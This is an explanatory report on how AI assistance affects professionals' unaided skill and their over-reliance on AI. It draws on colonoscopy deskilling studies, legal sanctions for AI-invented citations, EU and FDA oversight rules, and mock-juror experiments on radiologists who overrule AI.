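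In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raised the further possibility that doctors were tired or rushed, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. However, these figures leave out screening examinations, which stopped for most of the later period, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

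The fall was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4% and account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall. UCSF CODEX takes this pattern as a sign that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But the high initial rates may have been partly luck, as with Povyakalo's best mammogram readers, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this. Luck would explain why the best fell furthest, but not why the average fell. If luck were the only cause, centres with low initial rates should have improved, and none did.

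### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a single Japanese centre between January 2021 and December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, so doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked each group of doctors with a running score that rose or fell depending on whether each examination found an adenoma.

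Okumura and colleagues concluded that doctors' unaided detection of adenomas had not declined after AI was introduced. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% beforehand got better at finding adenomas without AI, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

Henry and East (2026) challenged this reassuring result in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, published in the journal *Endoscopy* in February. They pointed out that doctors had found more of the dangerous growths in the rooms without AI, and suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. That would be a harm from using the tool, not a loss of skill, and it would not show up in the adenoma detection rate, which counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one.

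The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* reports high-grade adenomas, whose cells are close to becoming cancerous, at 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers at 1.8% and 0.7%. These percentages overstate the differences between the groups. The groups were equal in size and had 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas, so the percentages appear to be shares of all growths found, and the AI group's total included more small growths. The number of cancers still differed by almost a factor of two, with 31 in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it.

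The researchers think unmeasured differences between the patients are the more likely cause. The cancers were 20.6 mm across on average, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook something that large because of a distracting box on the screen. They also acknowledge that their doctors switched between rooms throughout, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of AI from anything doctors learned by using it. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer.

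### What happened after AI was taken away

A third study followed doctors after the AI had gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all, and the researchers counted the share in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

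| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result is weak evidence about them individually.

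Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Japanese doctors were also still using AI, so this difference can't explain their result. But the Japanese study covered three years, in which ordinary learning could have outweighed a loss of skill, and a dip in the first few months might not stand out in the long-term trend.

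The studies also counted different things, so detecting fewer adenomas smaller than 5 mm would lower the Polish rate but not the Norwegian one.

The two results may be compatible. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI was introduced were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, with a margin from 0.53 to 0.89. A true value of 0.8 lies within both ranges and would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to about 24%.

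### How much of the search doctors hand over

AI can weaken a doctor's searching only if the doctor delegates some of the search to it. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI and found that they differed widely in how much they delegated to it.

Early-career doctors often responded to every alert and described the tool as extra eyes. Mid-career doctors usually did their own searching and used the AI as a backup, having learned to ignore its false alarms. Most late-career doctors stopped using it because they found the alerts distracting and doubted that it caught anything important they would have missed. Some tried it again every few months to see if it had improved.

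This could account for the Norwegian results. AI did not raise the experienced doctors' detection while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The explanation fits the Polish results less well, because those doctors had decades of experience and should have been among the least likely to depend on the tool. However, it came on automatically, so they did not choose when to use it.

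Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The findings rely on doctors' accounts of themselves in interviews, without detection rates that could show whether doctors who delegated more also lost more skill.

### Three things a fall can mean

A lower unaided score may mean that doctors have lost a skill, that they still have it but make less effort when the tool is absent, or, among newer doctors, that they never acquired it. Practice without AI might restore a lost skill, but a doctor who is searching less carefully may need only a reminder, and trainees who never acquired the skill would need different teaching.

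Osmani doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues give an explanation closer to this than their title suggests. They propose that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. They also cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen while they used AI. That finding is about doctors using the tool, so it doesn't show that they search less on days without it.

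In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more benign possibility they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This shift would be harmful only if nobody had kept up the old skill and the AI failed or was unavailable.

Different evidence would support each explanation:

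| Cause of the fall | What researchers would expect to see | How they could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Doctors miss growths even when they try hard, and improve only with practice | Pay doctors for each growth they spot in recorded examinations, before and after months of AI use |
| Less effort | Searches are shorter or less thorough on days without AI, and recover quickly | Record inspection time and eye movements on those days |
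| Skill never acquired | Trainees taught with AI do worse alone than those taught without it | Assign trainees to AI or ordinary teaching at random, then test both groups without AI |

The Polish researchers had no data on inspection time, so they could not check the simplest sign of reduced effort. The Norwegian result is consistent with effort recovering after AI is withdrawn, but it is equally consistent with no fall at all. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for periods with and without AI in different orders. Such trials would separate the effect of AI from changes in patients and workload over time.

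### Trainees

The little evidence on trainee endoscopists does not suggest that AI stops them from learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 examinations without AI after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, possibly because frequent alerts during training had made them look more carefully.

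The study included 6,000 patients but compared only three doctors with three others, so the difference is less precise than it looks. The doctors were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training, and one exceptionally careful doctor in one group could account for much of the gap.

In a letter published beside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's marks instead of growths. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off. That seems sensible, but Mori told Nature's news team in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling" (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

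### Other professions

Evidence from radiology is thinner, despite decades of computer-aided detection. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025) is a study of AI-supported training for radiology residents during the pandemic. But Sánchez found only one direct study of deskilling in medicine, the Polish one, and graded it as a signal that needs confirmation. His selection was not exhaustive, so he may have missed others.

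In law, the most direct test is a randomised trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes its four tasks:

1. Students summarised an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half had no AI.
2. All students answered six multiple-choice questions about the rule, without AI or the sources.
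3. All students applied the rule to a client's problem, without AI but with their own summary in front of them.
4. All students used Gemini to revise what they had written.

According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, AI improved the summaries by 50 to 70%. The students who had used AI also did better on the third task, and the researchers suggest that it had given them a stronger foundation for their own analysis. But they were working from better summaries, so their advantage doesn't show that they had become better at legal reasoning. The second task is a better test of what they had learned, and the AI group did no worse on it. In the last task, some of the stronger drafts got worse when students revised them with AI.

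A study at Cornell University suggests the opposite. Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School told Bloomberg Law (*University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*, 2026) that students who used AI on a first task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner. Giving up sooner sounds more like reduced effort than lost skill. Neither experiment can show what happens after months of use, and no published trial seems to have tested practising junior lawyers without AI after long use of it.

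Software engineering offers clearer evidence that people can complete a task with AI without learning from it. Lenharo describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had failed to learn something new rather than lost knowledge they already had.

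The best example of true skill loss may come from accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Forgetting is far more plausible over a decade than over three months.

### From weaker skill to over-reliance

Experience partly protected radiologists in Dratsch's experiment against wrong suggestions, and professionals who lose skill, or never gain it, could have less of that protection. They might then follow the tool more often, practise less and become weaker still. One reason for concern is that the AI group in the coding trial did particularly badly on questions that required finding errors in code, which is the skill needed to check an AI's work.

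Junior staff may face this problem just as employers start to value checking work over doing it. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), based on interviews with 13 interns and junior software developers, describes a "formative paradox" in which AI encourages shallow learning while the job increasingly depends on the critical judgement that such learning fails to build. Supervisors may not notice who is struggling. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, cites an earlier trial in which the weakest law students gained most from GPT-4, and argues that AI made weak performers look adequate.

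A tool that usually works can also hide a loss of skill. Suppose that 100 patients have adenomas and a doctor working alone finds them in 70. The AI marks adenomas in 80 of the 100, and the doctor accepts all of those marks and finds 70% of the other 20, for a total of 94. If the doctor's own skill then falls by a fifth, about as much as detection fell in Poland, the number found without AI drops from 70 to 56, but the number found with AI drops only from 94 to about 91. A hospital that always uses the tool might never notice the decline, even though the doctor now finds about 11 of the 20 cases the AI misses instead of 14.

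No published study appears to have measured whether people who lose skill also become more likely to follow wrong advice. The colonoscopy studies recorded how many growths doctors found, but not how they responded to the AI's mistakes. The experiments with planted errors recorded those responses, but did not follow the same people through months of AI use. To test the link, researchers could have doctors review recorded colonoscopies before and after a year of working with AI. Some recordings would have no AI marks, and others would have marks missing or in the wrong place. Researchers could then check whether the doctors whose unaided scores fell most also missed more of the growths the AI left unmarked.

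## Laws and professional rules that depend on human checking

Regulators and courts count on professionals to catch an AI's mistakes, although the evidence on whether they can is mixed. European and American rules on medical software assume that a trained person can review its output and overrule it. Courts hold lawyers responsible for every authority they cite, whatever tool found it.

### The European Union's awareness requirement

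Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The supplier must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output.

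Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act requires the supplier to make awareness of automation bias possible, but they argue that this puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. Over-reliance happens in the hospital or agency that uses the system, and its causes include motivation and the organisation of work. A supplier can put a warning on the screen but can't decide how many scans a hospital's radiologist reads in an hour. The Act does require the hospital to assign competent people to oversight.

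They also expect the requirement to be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias means knowing what an unbiased decision would have been.

Awareness of over-reliance may not help much. Students in Skitka's study still followed about half of the wrong directives after training, and a video on the pitfalls of AI made no difference to the radiologists who watched it. A supplier could therefore comply with Article 14 without reducing over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research, and they ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself.

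Article 14 does not apply yet because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Scan-reading software sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards before the requirements took effect (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

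### American rules on software that doctors can check

In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains the four conditions that Congress set:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heartbeat trace.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
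3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble may be exempt, but programs that predict a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours or raise an alarm for sepsis are devices. Programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms are also devices, because they analyse images. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved its position on urgency from the third condition to the fourth but still has not defined "time-critical".

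The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people can't adequately consider other information. Experiments only partly support this. Time pressure did not make the pathologists in Rosbach's study or the participants in Shaw and Nave's more likely to follow wrong advice, although it seemed to make the pathologists' resulting errors larger. But the rule is sensible even if urgency has no effect on trust, because a professional who has no time to review a recommendation can't catch its mistakes.

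For less urgent decisions, the fourth condition depends on what the software allows doctors to do, whether or not they do it. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, how they built and tested it, and any missing data about the patient. It says some developers may need to test usability, but sets no limit on how often doctors may follow wrong recommendations. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results can qualify for the exemption. In Qazi's trial, errors in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had AI training and ordinary medical references.

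### A lawyer's duty to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, honesty towards the court and supervision, to their use of generative AI. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026), the opinion brings AI tools under the rule on nonlawyer assistants, so a lawyer must supervise a chatbot's work much as they would a paralegal's.

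England's High Court described the duty in more detail in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments or the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as Peter LoDuca did in *Mata* when he signed his colleague's work. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone complies, and courts will ask whether they have done so.

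The judges noted that plenty of professional guidance on AI already existed. They decided that public criticism alone would rarely be enough for a lawyer who cites false cases, and that referring the lawyer to their regulator would usually be appropriate. Courts can also order the lawyer to pay the other side's wasted costs. The harshest penalties are for contempt of court, which can lead to two years in prison. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so a lawyer who merely trusted a chatbot too much would not be in contempt.

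Even a reputable database can briefly contain an invented case. Judge Castel attached the text of the fake Varghese decision to his 2023 order in Mata. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported that text, with working links to other fake cases. They removed it within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations.

In May 2026, in case No. SC2026-0673, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) changed what people promise when they sign a court document. From 15 June, anyone who signs one, including people without lawyers, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. An older part of the rule covers only what signers know and believe, but the new promise has no such limit, so an honest mistake can breach it.

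Florida's court also barred local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI. Several had imposed such requirements, creating what the chief justice called a "patchwork" of obligations. The new rule treats a lawyer who copies a false citation from a colleague's memo the same as one who copies it from ChatGPT. That makes sense if the problem is unchecked citations rather than AI itself.

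The phrase "accurately cited" may not clearly cover a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The Oregon Judicial Department explicitly requires people who use AI to prepare a filing to verify that each case exists, that each quotation appears in it, and that each paraphrase is objectively reasonable in light of what the case says.

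These duties apply to the people who file documents, but judges use AI too. In a survey reported by ComplexDiscovery, 61.6% of 112 federal judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work, and 45.5% said their court had offered no training. About 22% of the judges invited took part, so the true rate of use could be quite different.

### Oregon's tariff and the largest penalties

In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The court treated the matter as grave because the lawyer had breached a professional duty and taken up time the court owed to other cases, and because false precedent undermines the rule of law. It considered the amounts reasonable for what appeared to be a first offence.

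Later courts have used the tariff as a starting point:

| Case | False citations | False quotations or statements of law | Amount under the tariff | Actual fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringo | 2 | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | 15 | 8 | $15,500 | $15,500 |
| William Ghiorso's brief | 15 | 9 | $16,500 | $10,000 |

The appeals court capped Ghiorso's fine. ComplexDiscovery attributes this to his new checking procedures, while the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* mentions his serious health problems.

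Paying the other side's legal bills can cost far more than the fine. In Couvrette, a federal case about a family winery, costs and fees came to $94,704, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). The judge ordered a local lawyer to pay 15% of that sum because the lawyer had not participated meaningfully in the case, which allowed an out-of-state colleague to file the false material. The court also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims because the evidence suggested that the client had been involved, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

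In another large penalty, an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to their opponents' law firm, according to Bloomberg Government. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees. According to ComplexDiscovery, this was probably the largest fine a federal appeals court had imposed for false citations. The court fined the lawyers both for failing to check the citations and for defying an order to explain themselves.

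Such amounts are exceptional. ComplexDiscovery counted at least $145,000 in US penalties and costs in the first quarter of 2026. Oregon and the Sixth Circuit accounted for about $139,700 of that, and the reported total for February was $250.

### Whether penalties make lawyers check

No published study appears to have tested whether fines make lawyers check their citations. Fines and cases both rose in 2025. In April, a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, and by December courts were imposing much more. Over the last few months of the year, the number of cases Charlotin added to his database each day rose from two or three to five or six. The Sixth Circuit concluded that smaller fines had been inadequate, and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Bloomberg Government that a "ruinous" fine might be needed to get lawyers' attention.

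But cases could have risen even faster without the fines, because more lawyers were using AI. Charlotin's counts then fell during 2026, though he credits most of the drop to better tools. Researchers could measure the fines' effect more clearly by checking samples of briefs filed in Oregon before and after December 2025 and comparing the change with the change in states that have no tariff.

A rough calculation suggests why Oregon's tariff might have little effect by itself. Suppose a two-minute lookup costs a lawyer $10 of working time and courts notice one false citation in ten. The expected fine for each false citation is then $50, so a lawyer who cared only about money would look up citations only if more than one in five were false. In Couvrette, the fine and legal costs came to about $4,800 for each false citation or quotation. At that rate, checking would save money if more than one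 citation in 48 were false.

Detecting more errors would work about as well as raising penalties. If software helped courts catch nine out of ten false citations, the expected fine for each one would be $450 under the $500 tariff, and checking would save money if more than one citation in 45 were false.

Both approaches depend on lawyers knowing that their citations might be false. Steven Schwartz testified in Mata that he had not imagined ChatGPT could invent a case, so the prospect of a larger fine would not have worried him. Publicity about penalties could still make such lawyers aware of the risk.

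### Jurors and radiologists who overrule AI

Doctors can face lawsuits for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with wrong AI labels, has also studied how potential jurors judge a radiologist who misses something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first of these studies. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two imaginary lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

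In the second experiment, 282 people read about a brain bleed that an AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist also read it beforehand. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the exact counts. The table shows how often participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed cases:

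| Experiment | What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| First | Radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| First | AI also found nothing | 50% |
| First | AI also found nothing, and participants knew how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| First | AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| Second | AI found the bleed, radiologist read once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| Second | AI found the bleed, radiologist read twice | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

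A radiologist who misses a bleed is therefore in a much worse legal position if the AI found it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI. A radiologist who doubts a flag can order another test, but if the flag was false, the test puts the patient through needless anxiety and discomfort.

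Jurors also see a misleading sample of disagreements. Suppose an AI flags 100 possible bleeds, 95 of them falsely, and the radiologist correctly dismisses those 95 but also dismisses one of the five real bleeds. Only the patient with the missed bleed has a reason to sue, so the jury hears only about the case in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. Telling jurors how often the AI's flags are false would give them a fairer picture. Bernstein found that participants who learned the AI's error rates were more sympathetic to radiologists.

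Some deference to the AI may be good for patients. If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with a radiologist, fear of a lawsuit could lead radiologists to take a second look and find more bleeds. But that fear depends on how a missed bleed would look in court, not on whether the AI is right about the patient.

When the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell by about 22 percentage points. The experiment changed the number of readings as well as their order, so participants may simply have thought that two readings showed more care than one. The order of reading had a smaller effect on radiologists' actual decisions. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they judged the mammogram first.

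The participants responded individually to short written cases. They did not hear expert witnesses or discuss a verdict, so real juries may decide differently. The researchers also did not test whether the prospect of a lawsuit changes what radiologists do. In Bernstein's earlier experiment, radiologists accepted slightly more false alarms when the AI's result would stay on file, but this is only weak evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit might affect them.

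### Whether human oversight is a real safeguard

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Laux and Ruschemeier cite, he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Yet the promise of oversight, he argues, makes flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use, and when one causes harm, the company that made it and the agency that chose it can blame the person overseeing it.

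Another critic, Walter, complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

The experiments on wrong advice support the first part of Green's argument, although oversight can still be worth having when it works much less well than policymakers promise. Taib's mammogram readers overlooked most of the cancers that their AI had missed, but they found the rest.

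Courts have sometimes blamed the individual user, as Green expects. Calvert describes how a federal judge penalised a lawyer at the American firm Morgan & Morgan in 2025 over eight invented cases, which the firm's own AI platform had produced. A Massachusetts judge later cited the episode when refusing to let the lawyer appear in another case. The Ayinde judgment extends responsibility to the leaders of law firms. Makers of AI tools may also face claims. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, saying it had spent about $300,000 responding to documents that an opponent had drafted with ChatGPT. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

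Defenders of human oversight can reply that people have a reason to check decisions they must answer for, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability might help less if people are penalized mainly for disagreeing with the machine, as seems to happen in the mock lawsuits.

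The argument for making professionals responsible for checking AI advice is stronger for some tasks than for others. A lawyer can quickly look up a case, so it is reasonable to make the lawyer responsible for doing so. Radiologists and triage nurses often have no such quick check. Making them responsible gives them a reason to look for errors but doesn't make the errors easier to find.

An alternative is to test the person and the tool together before anyone relies on them. Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm effectively before the agencies adopt it. For a medical tool, clinicians could judge similar cases with and without it. The cases would need to include enough of the tool's real mistakes to measure how many the clinicians catch. Testing the tool alone is not enough, as the early estimates of CAD's benefits showed.

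In a joint test of a tool that is wrong in 1% of cases, 20 clinicians judging 100 cases each would meet only about 20 mistakes between them. Adding mistakes makes the result more precise but may make clinicians warier than they would be at work. Their behaviour can also change after months of use, and a software update can change the tool's mistakes, so hospitals would need to repeat the test.

A test would still make it easier to assign responsibility. If radiologists caught most of a tool's mistakes when they read 30 scans an hour, that would be little evidence that they would do as well at a hospital that made them read 60. That hospital could not fairly blame a radiologist who missed an error without first explaining why it had doubled the pace.
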